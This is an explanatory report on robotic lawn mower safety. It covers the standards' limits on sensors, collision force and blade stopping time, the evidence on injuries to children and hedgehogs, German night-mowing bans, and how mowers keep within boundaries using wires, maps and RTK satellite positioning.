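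The current international standard, IEC's edition 2.2, combines the second edition from 2017 with amendments from 2020 and 2021. It covers battery-powered mowers of up to 75 volts. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2021) revised the rules on collision sensors.

The European version is slightly behind the IEC's. CENELEC based it on the 2012 edition and has amended it three times. The latest amendment, in April 2021, adopted the main changes the IEC had made up to 2020. A Czech database of harmonised standards, with entries up to September 2026, lists the BSI text with all three amendments. Since October 2023, manufacturers who use this harmonised standard to meet EU law have had to comply with the 2021 amendment.

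A draft fourth amendment, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), would bring in the IEC's 2021 changes, but it was not on the Czech list. Larger revisions are under way because a new Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's Machinery Directive in January 2027. ISS's *EN 50636-2-107 Edition 2* (2024), a notice from the Serbian standards institute, records a project to align the mower standard with the regulation. A separate draft standard, IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), covers robotic mowers of up to 250 volts. For now, the 2021 amendment sets the limits that matter in the EU.

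### Detecting a person before contact

Every robotic mower must have at least one obstruction sensor, which CENELEC defines as a device that senses a person or an obstruction, with or without touching it. The simplest kind detects contact, like the bumper on a robot vacuum. Some mowers also have a camera or an ultrasonic sensor that detects obstacles from a distance.

A manufacturer may use a non-contact sensor to slow the mower so that it hits people with less force. If the mower needs the sensor to stay within the force limit, the 2021 amendment to the BSI standard requires the sensor to respond to a test target. The target is a rigid, non-metallic cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, standing on end. It must match the background in colour or shade and be at the same temperature as its surroundings.

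Under these conditions, a metal detector would miss the target, as would a thermal sensor that detects body heat. The target also may not stand out against the grass in a camera image.

The dimensions suggest a small child's leg. A sensor that points straight ahead from 25 cm above the ground could pass the test and still miss a hedgehog, a child lying on the lawn or a hand reaching for a ball, which are all much lower. A mower that stays within the force limit without slowing down does not have to pass this test, even if its maker advertises a camera that recognises obstacles.

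### Energy, force and stopping time in a collision

If the mower does hit something, the 2021 amendment limits its kinetic energy to 5 joules. A one-kilogram bag of sugar has about that much after falling half a metre, and it is roughly 30 times the energy of the robot vacuum in the earlier example. The limit sets a maximum speed for a mower of mass m:

v = √(2 × 5 J / m)

A 10 kg mower can therefore travel at up to 1 m/s, but a 40 kg mower can travel at no more than 0.5 m/s.

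The standard also limits how hard the mower may push against an obstacle, to 260 newtons (about the weight of 27 kg) during the first half-second after impact and 130 newtons (about the weight of 13 kg) after that. The half-second appears to start once the force exceeds 50 newtons. The higher limit covers the initial knock, while the lower one matters most when the mower has pinned somebody's leg against a wall and its wheels are still driving. For guidance on such values, the standard refers to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people.

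A mower can meet the energy limit and still exceed the force limit. If its bumper behaves like a spring, the peak force is twice the kinetic energy divided by the distance the bumper compresses. At 5 J, the bumper must compress by at least 2 × 5 / 260 metres, or about 3.8 cm, to keep the force below 260 N. A 10 kg mower moving at 0.5 m/s has 1.25 J of kinetic energy, so about 1 cm of compression is enough.

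Laboratories measure a mower's collision force by letting it run into a gauge on a level surface. On a 20-degree slope, a 10 kg mower's weight could add about 34 N to its downhill push, so a mower close to the 130 N limit on level ground might exceed it.

The mower must also stop before its blades reach whatever it has touched. Once the obstruction sensor responds, the drive has to stop within

t = D / v

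where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point of the circle traced by the blade tips, and v is its speed as it approaches. For example, if the blades begin 15 cm behind the front edge and the mower travels at 0.5 m/s, the drive has 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.3 seconds, to stop.

A mower that kept its full speed for those 0.3 seconds would travel 15 cm, and its blades would just reach the point where the front edge made contact. In practice it slows down. If it continues at full speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly for 0.2, it travels 10 cm and its blades stay 5 cm short of that point. Doubling the speed would halve the time available, so designers have a reason to keep mowers slow or set the blades well back.

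This calculation assumes that the obstacle stays still and triggers the sensor as soon as the front edge touches it. A leg will probably trigger the sensor on contact, but fingers lying flat in the grass may slip under the shell without pressing on it.

The blades are allowed to keep turning during a collision. After the sensor first responds, the mower has three seconds to move away in another direction and release the sensor, and the blades have to stop only if it doesn't do so. This is practical for a machine that regularly bumps into trees, but it leaves a person who has just been hit standing beside running blades.

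Reversing is partly exempt from the sensor requirement. With its blades running, the mower may move in a direction that no sensor covers, but only as far as the distance between the blades and its edge on that side. The blades then reach no farther than where that edge started, so a foot just behind the mower should remain outside their path. With the blades off, the mower may travel up to twice its own length without a working sensor in the direction of travel.

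### The foot probe

The mower's shell has to keep feet away from the blades, because stopping the wheels does not protect somebody who pushes a foot under the mower. Laboratories test the shell by pushing a foot probe, which is a model of a foot, towards the blades.

Under the 2021 amendment, the tester holds the base of the probe horizontally at any height, then tips it by up to 15 degrees forwards or backwards. The tester pushes the probe towards the mower from all around it, because a child can approach from any side. Each push ends when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons, when the shell lifts or moves, or when the probe touches the path of the blades. The shell protects as intended if the probe stops before it reaches that path.

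The probes have become more specific over time. In 2017, IEC added a test for a standing child's foot, and edition 2.2 also has a probe for a kneeling child. A kneeling child's foot lies flat with the toes pointing backwards, so it may fit under a lower edge than a standing child's foot would. In Europe, CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018) covered the foot probe test, and the 2021 amendment applies the same procedure with two different probes. A separate finger probe is used for hands.

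Twenty newtons is a gentle push, about the weight of 2 kg. A 12 kg toddler who leans a third of their weight against the mower pushes with about 39 N. The test does not show how much further the foot would go under that force, which might bend the shell or make the mower slide or tip. If the shell lifts during the test, the push ends, and protection in a real garden then depends on the lift and tilt sensors.

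### What two seconds means for a hand

A tilt sensor works alongside the lift sensor and detects when the mower reaches a preset angle. CENELEC also describes a rollover sensor, which detects when the mower is upside down.

The BSI standard requires the blades to stop within two seconds of a lift or tilt sensor responding. If the mower then tries to free itself, for example after climbing onto a tree root, it must move in a different direction with the blades still stopped.

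A two-second blade stopping time is probably short enough for an adult who grips the mower by its sides, lifts it and turns it over to look underneath, but it is too long for a child who raises one edge with one hand and reaches under it with the other. A hand moving at 1 m/s would cover a 12 cm gap between the edge and the blades in 0.12 seconds, during which a blade disc spinning at 2,500 revolutions per minute turns five times. If the disc slowed evenly to a stop over the full two seconds, it would turn about 42 times, and a disc with three blades would pass the same point about 125 times.

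The time limit therefore mainly protects people who reach the blades later and does little to protect a hand or foot already under the shell. The safety of a hand that moves in quickly depends on the distance to the blades and how early the sensor responds.

The British committee's objection to the 60-degree lift-sensor angle appears again in BSI (2018), the next British edition. The foreword contains no further reasoning, but the concern may be how high one end of the mower can be raised before the sensor has to respond. If the sensor does not have to respond until the mower's body is at 60 degrees to the ground, the raised end of a 60 cm long mower would be 60 × sin 60°, or about 52 cm, above the grass. At 10 degrees it would be only about 10 cm up.

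If a person lifts one end of the mower at 25 cm per second, the mower takes about 2.1 seconds to tilt to 60 degrees and 0.4 seconds to tilt to 10. Adding two seconds for the blades to stop brings the totals to 4.1 and 2.4 seconds. For most of the extra 1.7 seconds, the opening is large enough for a child's whole arm.

This is an unfavourable reading of the 60-degree rule, because a tilt sensor might respond earlier and a manufacturer can fit a more sensitive lift sensor than the standard requires. But greater sensitivity causes more false alarms, as it does with a vacuum's cliff sensors. A mower that stopped its blades at every bump would leave much of the grass uncut, so manufacturers and standards committees have a reason to tolerate some movement.

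The standard's safety signs tell owners to disable the mower before they lift it or work on it. They can do this with a removable key or similar device, or by removing the batteries if this takes no tools and no pack weighs more than 5 kg. The lift sensor is meant to protect people who ignore the signs and children who cannot read them.

### Fixed and pivoting blades

The harm a blade can do depends partly on how it is attached. A fixed blade is a rigid bar or disc that turns as one piece, so all of its energy is behind the cutting edge when it strikes something. Pivoting blades are small and attached loosely around the edge of a spinning disc. The rotation throws them outwards to cut grass, but they can swing back when they hit something hard.

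The energy of a rotating object is

E = ½ × I × ω²

where ω is its angular velocity in radians per second and I is its moment of inertia, which increases with its mass and with the distance of that mass from the axis.

A fixed 300-gram steel bar 24 cm long has a moment of inertia of about 0.00144 kg·m². At 2,500 revolutions per minute, or 262 radians per second, its kinetic energy is about 49 joules, nearly ten times the limit for the whole mower in a collision. A 3-gram pivoting blade on a disc of the same size moves at about 31 m/s and has only about 1.5 joules.

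Designers therefore have good reason to prefer small pivoting blades, which should be less likely to break bones or throw stones with dangerous force. However, a sharp edge moving at 31 m/s, or about 113 km/h, can still cut a finger badly. After the first blade swings back, the disc keeps turning and brings the other blades to the same place.

ISO's *Powered lawn and garden equipment*, a planned standard for petrol-driven robotic mowers, covers all mowers with metal blades, but includes those with non-metallic pivoting blades only if each blade has at least 10 joules of energy.

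The European standard also uses rotational energy in its rules for electronic faults. Testers introduce circuit faults one at a time and check how the blades stop. The blades may take up to twice their normal stopping time if the mower then needs a manual restart and permits only one attempt. They may also still be turning after twice the normal time if they have no more than 0.1 joules of rotational energy left. When testers repeat the test in this second case, the blades must either stop within the normal limit or stay disabled until a qualified technician repairs the mower.

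For the 300-gram bar, 0.1 joules corresponds to about 113 revolutions per minute, or roughly two turns a second. The online sample of the 2021 amendment gives the energy formula as E = ½Iω instead of E = ½Iω², so the result is not an energy. Anyone who used that version with the bar's figures would get 0.1 at about 1,300 revolutions per minute and might accept a blade that was still spinning at more than half its normal speed.

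*Prüfbericht*, a report on the type test of a robotic mower for the Chinese company SUMEC, takes 156 pages to cover the European standard and its three amendments. A type test examines samples of a model, so it cannot show whether the lift sensor on a particular mower still works after five summers of use in mud and wet grass.

### The stop button

The vacuum that caught the woman's hair in Changwon kept running while she looked for the power switch. The mower standard's stop button specification is meant to prevent a similar delay. The button must be in a prominent position on top of the mower and work with a single action. It must measure at least 35 mm across its narrower dimension, and at least a fifth of its surface must stand 5 mm or more above the area around it. Pressing the raised part with a force of 30 newtons must be enough to operate the button.

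The stop button overrides every other control and stops all moving parts, so somebody who has never seen the mower before can stop it without an app or a password. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers* (2021), a guide from the European garden machinery industry for officials who check products on sale, shows the stop button in its opening diagram as one of three parts, along with the mower and the charging station.

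Restarting is deliberately harder, to keep a toddler who presses the button again from starting the blades. It takes two separate actions, a code of at least four characters, or several keystrokes in response to prompts.

A stop button helps only if somebody within reach knows to press it. An adult can bend down and press it, but a small child with a trapped foot probably would not know to, and the owner may be at work.

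### Evidence from driven mowers

Injury records show what happens when mowers are used in gardens rather than tested against a standard in a laboratory. Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues (2023), in *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*, cite an estimate that lawn mowers injure about 10,000 children a year in the United States, and that 5% of these injuries result in amputations. Their own survey covers 140 children injured by riding mowers, which carry a human driver, so it shows how children come into contact with blades but not how often robotic mowers hurt people.

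Of the 140 children, 57% were between two and four years old, and 69% were bystanders. Where the mower's direction was known, 77% of the bystanders were hurt while it was reversing. Typically, a child walks up to a running mower, and the driver, who is looking elsewhere and cannot hear the child over the engine, turns or backs into them. Nearly all the bystanders lost part of their body or were left with a permanent disability.

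These figures overstate the severity of mower injuries in general. The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook pages for mower accident survivors and their supporters, so families with minor injuries had less reason to take part. A robotic mower is also much lighter and slower than a riding mower, and its rules limit how far it can reverse without a sensor while the blades are running. Jennissen and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for riding mowers, which would prevent the blades from turning at all while the mower reverses.

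The children's behaviour is more likely to carry over to robotic mowers. Among the injured bystanders whose history was known, 73% had previously ridden on a mower, and the researchers suggest that such rides teach children to see the machine as a toy. A robotic mower is low enough for a toddler to climb on and may look even more like a toy. The standard includes a sign against riding on the mower, but most of the children in the survey were too young to read one.

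## Hedgehogs and the case for banning night mowing

The test probes for robotic mowers represent human feet and fingers, but animals use lawns too. The European hedgehog, a nocturnal insect-eater that grows to about 25 cm long, increasingly lives in gardens and parks. Its numbers are falling in several western European countries. Researchers blame traffic, habitat loss, a shortage of insects and other causes, and some now also suspect robotic mowers.

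The 2015 edition of the European mower standard, as published by BSI, excludes environmental hazards other than noise, so a mower can comply without being tested for harm to animals. Berger (2023) explains in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* that German law bans noisy garden machinery between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. and on Sundays, but that robotic mowers are usually quiet enough to be exempt. They can therefore run unattended at night, when hedgehogs are feeding.

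### Collisions with dead hedgehogs

Claims that robotic mowers kill hedgehogs rested mostly on rumour until *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) reported tests of 18 models on 70 dead hedgehogs. The animals had died at Danish rescue centres and had no visible injuries. The researchers sorted them into four weight classes: dependent juveniles under 200 g, independent juveniles, adults from 600 g and large adults from 900 g.

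Each mower ran into one animal from each class in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, and standing with its head towards it. This made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all. The mower usually started 3 m away on a flat lawn, so it was at full speed with its blades running when it arrived. The researchers graded the result:

- **0:** the mower avoids the hedgehog without touching it.
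- **1:** the mower nudges the hedgehog and turns away.
- **2:** the mower flips or partly lifts the hedgehog, then turns away.
- **3:** the mower drives at least partly over the hedgehog without breaking its skin.
- **4:** the blades injure the hedgehog, with anything from a small puncture to disembowelment.
- **A:** the mower passes over a juvenile under 200 g without detecting it and leaves no visible injury.

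No mower achieved a grade 0, because even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera had to touch a hedgehog to detect it. Touch is an unreliable signal with such a light animal. A 500-gram hedgehog weighs about 5 newtons, so it will probably slide or tip before it pushes back much harder than that.

If the mower climbs onto the hedgehog, the lift sensor should stop the blades, but the standard allows two seconds for this. A mower that kept driving at 0.4 m/s would travel 80 cm in that time, more than three times the length of a large hedgehog.

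The researchers report that no model detected the dependent juveniles. The results for individual mowers suggest a few exceptions. Honda's Miimo HRM 40 Live had ten tests graded 1 or 2, but only nine of its tests used heavier animals, so at least one of the ten used a juvenile. In 36 of the 54 juvenile tests, the mower passed over the animal and left no visible injury. This may make the mowers look safer than they are, because the researchers set them to their highest cutting height to spare the grass, and a lower setting would have brought the blades closer to the juvenile.

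The table leaves out those 36 tests.

| Mower | Blades | Tests counted | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardena Sileno Life | Pivoting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 315X | Pivoting | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 40 Live | Pivoting | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 450X | Pivoting | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Worx Landroid M | Pivoting | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 305 | Pivoting | 9 | 2 | 0 |
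| Gardena Sileno City | Pivoting | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 105 | Pivoting | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| LandXcape LX8212i | Pivoting | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Worx Landroid L | Pivoting | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Stiga Autoclip 530 SG | Fixed | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Grouw M900 | Pivoting | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Robomow RS635 PRO | Fixed | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Kress Mission KR111 | Pivoting | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Ambrogio 4.0 Elite | Fixed | 11 | 0 | 7 |
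| AL-KO Robolinho 1150 | Fixed | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Stihl iMow 422PC | Fixed | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 3000 | Pivoting | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Mowers with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 27 of 50 tests (54%), and those with pivoting blades in 18 of 130 (14%). However, the Honda HRM 3000, which had the highest injury rate of any mower, has pivoting blades and caused 8 of those 18 injuries. The researchers also suggest that the powerful machinery needed for fixed blades makes a mower less sensitive to contact, so the blades may not explain the whole difference.

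Seven models caused no grade 4 injuries, but each had only 9 to 12 counted tests. As with robot vacuums and pet waste, that is too few to rule out a high failure rate.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reported a second round of tests, on 19 models, that weakened the case against fixed blades. The 2021 analysis had treated every collision as independent, although the collisions came from only 18 machines. The new analysis allowed for differences between models, and no technical feature clearly changed the chance of injury. But only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, so a real effect of blade type would have been hard to detect.

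The chance of injury did depend on the hedgehog's height. It was highest at about 7 cm and fell for taller animals. One mower seemed to avoid a hedgehog without touching it, but drove over the animal when the researchers repeated the test.

Newer models generally did less harm than older ones. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters in Sweden, and only Husqvarna and Stihl had agreed to supply mowers.

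### How often mowers injure hedgehogs in gardens

Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they could not say how often hedgehogs and mowers meet or how live hedgehogs respond. Both matter for the number of injuries:

injuries per hedgehog per year = encounters per year × chance of collision per encounter × chance of injury per collision

The tests on dead animals estimate only the last term. To learn more about the second, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Facing Danger*, sent a mower without blades towards 50 live hedgehogs that were about to leave a rescue centre. Each hedgehog faced it twice, at night. The mower stopped one metre away from the first ten animals and half a metre away from the rest.

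In 43 of the 100 trials, the hedgehog stayed as the researchers had placed it, upright with its head tucked in. It ran away in 15 trials and curled up in only one. In most of the others, it stayed upright but pointed its snout in another direction.

German cities often justify night bans by saying that hedgehogs curl up instead of fleeing. Bremen gives this reason in its order. The experiment suggests that hedgehogs rarely curl up, at least before contact, but one that stands still also stays in the mower's path. Hedgehogs can run at up to 50 metres a minute, while Husqvarna's mowers have top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute, so many hedgehogs could escape if they ran.

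The experiment could not show what the hedgehogs would do at the last moment. At its test speed of 0.38 m/s, the mower would have covered the remaining half metre in 1.3 seconds. Most of the animals were also hand-raised juveniles that had probably never encountered a mower. The hedgehogs were more cautious in their second trial, so experience may offer some protection.

Injury records show harm to hedgehogs, but not how much of it robotic mowers cause. Over 16 months, Berger, a biologist at the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin, used a Facebook group to collect reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts. At least 175 died or had to be put down, 47% of the total and 59% of those whose fate was known. At least 60% had been injured more than 12 hours before anyone found them.

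Trimmers and ordinary mowers also cut hedgehogs, so Berger compared injuries by day of the week. If those machines caused most of the injuries, the number should drop on Sundays, when German law bans their use. It did not, which is consistent with robotic mowers causing many of the injuries. But the differences between days were not statistically significant, and people may find more hedgehogs at weekends because they spend more time in the garden.

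SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* (2026) nevertheless attributes all 370 injuries to robotic mowers. Berger's figures do not support that. They also cannot give an injury rate, because Germany lacks reliable estimates of its hedgehog population.

Karlsruhe's city administration had received no reports of hedgehogs hurt by mowers. This is weak evidence of safety, since injured hedgehogs tend to hide and people who find one are more likely to call a vet than the city.

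The number of injuries is therefore unknown, but stopping at night is little inconvenience to most owners. In Germany in June, a mower can run for more than 15 hours a day even if it has to stop half an hour before sunset and wait until half an hour after sunrise.

### A hedgehog test and better sensors

After their second round of collisions, Rasmussen and colleagues proposed a standard test with two hedgehog dummies. One would weigh less than 400 g and stand 7 cm high, and the other would weigh more than 600 g and stand at least 10 cm high. The mower would hit each dummy 60 times, 20 times head-on and 20 times with the snout turned to each side. A mower would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if every result was grade 2 or better, and a single grade 4 would mean failure.

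A mower that caused a grade 4 injury in 5% of collisions would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through all 120 tests without causing one. At 1% of collisions, the chance would be about 30%. The test would therefore reliably catch dangerous models, but a label would not guarantee that a mower never injures a hedgehog.

The researchers want the test to become part of the European approval process, but that seems to be some way off. In *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, May 2026), a group of Green members of the German parliament called for better protection of hedgehogs. They want the government to develop a standard test and make certification a condition of sale by 2030, according to *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter*, an article on the technology site iphone-ticker.

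Manufacturers cite better technology. In *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (Schuler, 2026), Stihl says its newer machines have improved. *Mähroboter*, an article on the site ifun, reports that Eufy advertises a camera that recognises pets and small wild animals, and that MOVA says its system takes several hundred types of object into account. None of the 19 mowers in the second round of collision tests had a camera.

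In September 2026, eufy also showed a mower with a thermal camera at the IFA trade fair in Berlin. Thermal imaging is a promising way to find a warm animal on cool grass at night. The proposed test would need a heated dummy to show whether such a camera works, because dead hedgehogs and unheated dummies have no body heat.

Owners disagree about whether a ban is needed. In the comments on ifun's article, one says that his Segway mower has night vision and keeps well clear of every living thing. Another replies that an owner would notice an injury only if he happened to find the hedgehog. Some commenters on iphone-ticker's article point out that grass is usually damp at night anyway, while others object to more regulation or to restrictions on mowers people have already bought.

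### Night bans and their enforcement

Since October 2024, the city of Cologne (Stadt Köln) has banned robotic mowers from running between half an hour before sunset and half an hour after sunrise. Marburg, Hanau and the districts of Gießen and Kassel use the same hours, according to WNOZ's *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter soll Igel schützen*. Leipzig, Düsseldorf, Bremen and Mainz also have bans, according to 5min.at's *Todesfalle Mähroboter*.

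Erlangen's *Allgemeinverfügung* instead sets fixed hours, banning robotic mowing from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m. Fixed hours are easier to remember and program, but they match hedgehogs' active hours less closely. In late October, after the clocks go back, the sun sets at about 5 p.m., so a mower is allowed to run for two hours after sunset. The order also restricts trimmers and ordinary mowers around trees and shrubs unless the user first checks for hedgehogs.

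Most of these bans rest on Germany's Federal Nature Conservation Act, which forbids injuring or killing specially protected animals and lets local conservation authorities take the measures needed to enforce this. Stadt Krefeld (2025) considers a night ban a reasonable restriction under the act. Stadt München, however, recorded legal doubts about the Cologne model and recommended that the mayor press for a national ban instead. Essen relies mainly on public information. In September 2026, the district of Ludwigsburg only asked owners to switch their mowers off at night, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Landratsamt Ludwigsburg* (2026).

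Stadt Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026) allows fines of up to €50,000. But Cologne's conservation authority had no violations on record when Karlsruhe asked about its experience. Owners may be complying, or nobody may be checking private gardens after dark.

Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban, partly because it lacked the staff to enforce one. It also preferred the existing law because that law punishes actual harm to an animal rather than potentially dangerous behaviour. But the existing law is hard to enforce too, because an injured hedgehog may crawl away and die before anyone can link it to a particular mower. Breaches of a night ban would be easier to notice, since neighbours can see or hear a mower running. The cantonal parliament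 has yet to vote on the ban.

The Green motion in the German parliament would avoid much of this problem by building the time limit into the mower. From 2027, new models would need a lock that prevents night mowing whatever settings the owner chooses. By March 2027, manufacturers would also have to offer free updates for existing mowers that have a light sensor, an internet connection or app control. Sports clubs would be exempt.

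A mower could calculate the time of sunset from the date and its location, or it could measure the light, although a bright garden lamp might cause a false reading. Owners of older mowers without any of these features would still have to make sure they don't run at night.

Even a reliable lock would leave some animals at risk, because hedgehogs sometimes come out during the day, and young hares, fledglings and amphibians may also be on the lawn. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore advise owners to mow only by day and to check the grass before starting the mower.

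## Keeping a robot inside a marked area: virtual walls, boundary wires and satellite positioning

A robot mower needs a boundary to keep it on the lawn, and many gardens have no fence or wall to provide one. Where there is no physical barrier, makers of mowers and vacuums set boundaries with infrared beams, lines on a stored map, buried wires and satellite positioning.

### Virtual walls

A virtual wall is a small battery-powered beacon that the owner places beside a doorway. It shines a narrow infrared beam across the opening, and the beam flickers in a set pattern. When the robot vacuum's receiver detects that pattern, the robot turns away as if it had touched a wall.

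A virtual wall stops the robot only while the robot can detect the beacon's signal, unlike a cliff sensor, which stops it when the signal is missing. If the beacon's battery runs flat, or a bag in the doorway blocks the beam, the robot drives through without warning the owner. This hardly matters if the beacon protects a dog's water bowl, but it makes a virtual wall a poor guard for a staircase or an open front door.

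A family in Pori, Finland, lost a robot vacuum one evening while its owner was out, and a search did not find it. *Tämän vuoksi robotti-imuri onnistui karkaamaan omistajaltaan Porissa* (2026), an article on the Finnish technology site Dawn.fi, identifies the robot from a newspaper photograph as probably a Roomba 620 from the late 2010s. That model has no map and turns by a random amount after each collision. According to the article, someone had probably left a door open, and one of those turns pointed the robot at the gap.

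The vacuum's only boundary had been the walls of the house, so once outside it had far fewer obstacles to turn it back. At 0.3 m/s, a vacuum that meets nothing travels 360 m in 20 minutes, well out of range of the signal that guides it to its dock.

### No-go zones on a stored map

Newer vacuums make a map as they clean, using a camera or a lidar, which is a laser scanner that measures the distance to walls and furniture. The owner draws a no-go zone on this map in an app. To stay out of the zone, the robot repeats four steps many times a second:

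1. It estimates how far it has moved from the turning of its wheels.
2. It corrects the estimate by finding the position where its latest camera or lidar measurements best fit the stored map.
3. It checks whether its planned path enters the zone, which the app has saved as a polygon. A common method is to draw a straight line from a point on the path to somewhere far outside the map and count how many sides of the polygon it crosses. An odd number means that the point is inside.
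4. If the path enters the zone, the robot turns.

The polygon check is exact, so most mistakes come from the position estimate. Tracking wheel rotation alone is not accurate enough, because a 2-degree heading error puts the robot 21 cm off course after 6 m. The robot also has to keep its whole body out of the zone. If it is 35 cm wide and its position may be wrong by 5 cm, its centre must stay at least 22.5 cm (17.5 + 5) from the line.

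If somebody picks the robot up and puts it down 4 m further east, and it carries on from its old position estimate, every no-go zone shifts 4 m east too. Robots can often detect that they have been lifted because their wheels drop, and then search the whole map for the place that best matches their sensor readings. This search can pick the wrong room in a home with two similar bedrooms. On a different floor, the robot may find no match and start a new map, which has no zones until the owner draws them again.

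Moving the furniture causes a milder version of the same problem. The walls usually provide enough fixed detail to correct for one moved sofa, but in a room where furniture hides most of the walls, the best fit may be half a metre out. Cliff sensors will still detect the stairs in all these cases, but a zone that protects a baby's play mat has no backup sensor.

### The boundary wire

The traditional boundary for a robotic mower is a wire that the owner pegs down or buries around the lawn. According to Which?'s *Product recall Husqvarna robot lawn mowers pose a risk of fire*, the wire starts and ends at the charging station, which passes a weak current through it to create a field that the mower can detect.

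The strength of the magnetic field near a long straight wire is

B = μ₀ × I / (2π × r)

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a constant. For example, a current of 0.1 amps produces about 0.02 microtesla at a distance of one metre. The Earth's magnetic field is some 2,500 times stronger, but it is steady. The charging station therefore sends the current in rapid pulses, which the mower's coils can separate from the steady background.

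The direction of the field shows which side of the wire the mower is on. If the current runs anticlockwise as seen from above, the field points up inside the loop and down just outside it. Reversing the current would swap the two, so the pulses need a lopsided shape, such as a short strong pulse one way followed by a long weak one the other way. The coil registers this shape inside the loop and an upside-down version outside it. A distinctive code in the pulses also helps the mower ignore a neighbour's wire.

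An owner can use the same wire to protect a pond in the middle of the lawn. The wire runs out to the pond, goes around it and returns right beside the outgoing stretch. The currents in those two stretches flow in opposite directions, so their fields nearly cancel and the mower drives over the wire. Around the pond the wire is a single strand, so its field isn't cancelled and the mower turns back.

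If a spade cuts the wire, current stops flowing around the loop, so the mower loses its signal and stops. A wire that has moved is harder to detect. If a dog digs up one corner and drags it onto the pavement, the signal is as good as before and the mower follows the wire to its new position, though the owner can see that the wire is in the wrong place.

The mower standard also covers the signal source, because IEC's 2020 amendment lists it among the mower's peripherals. The European text limits the voltage on the boundary wire to a level that is safe to touch.

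### Satellite positioning to the centimetre

Many newer mowers need no wire. The owner marks the edge of the lawn in an app, often by steering the mower around it once, and the mower then compares its position with the saved line, as a vacuum does indoors. This requires a much more accurate position than a phone can provide. Phone-grade GPS is accurate to within about 4.9 m under an open sky, according to the *Wire-free Robot Mower RTK Accuracy Guide for Precise Boundary Mapping in 2026* from RTKdata, a commercial positioning service. In many gardens, an error of that size would put the mower on a neighbour's property. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organisation, reports that some mowers use ordinary GPS only to track where they have already cut.

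GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. An ordinary receiver times a code in each satellite's signal to work out how far away the satellite is. Real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK, also measures the radio wave that carries the code. On the main GPS frequency this wave is about 19 cm long, and a good receiver can measure its position within a single wave to about a hundredth of that length, or 2 mm. The distance to the satellite is

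distance = λ × (N + φ)

where λ is the wavelength, φ is the measured fraction of a wave and N is the number of whole waves in between. With the satellite about 20,000 km away, N is around 105 million, and the receiver cannot count it directly.

A reference station helps the mower find N. The station stays at a fixed point, so it can compare the satellite signals it receives with those it should receive there. Errors from the atmosphere and the satellites' clocks are almost the same for a mower a short distance away, so the mower can use the station's corrections to cancel most of them. The mower's software then searches for the combination of whole numbers that best fits the signals from all the satellites at once.

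If one combination fits clearly better than the rest, the mower has a "fixed" solution, which is accurate to 1–2 cm horizontally near the station under open sky, according to RTKdata. If no combination stands out, the software treats each N as a decimal, which gives a "float" solution with an error of a few centimetres to about a metre.

Manufacturers' figures assume good conditions. Husqvarna's *Troubleshooting satellite connection and internet coverage issues in EPOS® wire free installations* claims centimetre-level accuracy, and EIN Presswire's *GPS vs RTK Robot Mowers*, a press release promoting the GoKo M6 mower, gives 1 to 3 cm. These accuracy figures are not safety margins, because they do not show how far inside the line a mower turns or how large its worst errors are.

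Trees weaken satellite signals, and buildings block them. A wall can also reflect a signal, which lengthens its path and makes the satellite seem further away. Roborock's *Co mám dělat pokud kontrolka na referenční stanici RTK nesvítí zeleně* tells owners to put the reference station at least 2 m from trees, buildings and high fences. Smart Dots' *550 450 EPOS Error Searching for Satellites* points out that even a well-placed system can lose precision at certain times of day because the satellites move.

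Some new mowers don't need a station in the garden. *Nie musisz stawiać masztu. Te roboty koszące korzystają z satelity* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that Segway Navimow now sends corrections from the cloud. Owners don't have to put up a mast, but the mower depends on a phone or Wi-Fi network. In another Spider's Web article, *Kosiarka niczym terenówka. Segway Navimow pojedzie po wszystkim* (2026), an interviewer raised the patchy mobile coverage in Polish suburbs and villages, and the company's chief executive would not disclose its contracts with phone operators. Husqvarna says its cloud-corrected mowers will not operate without an internet connection; they pause until the signal improves.

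### Boundaries from cameras and lidar

A camera or lidar can locate a mower on a saved map by recognising tree trunks and house walls, while the boundary remains the line that the owner marked. Navimow's H2 is meant to keep working under trees by switching between positioning methods, which takes 20 milliseconds according to Spider's Web. At 0.5 m/s, the mower would travel only 1 cm during the switch. Lidar works in the dark, but it needs objects around it to measure, and a large open lawn may have few.

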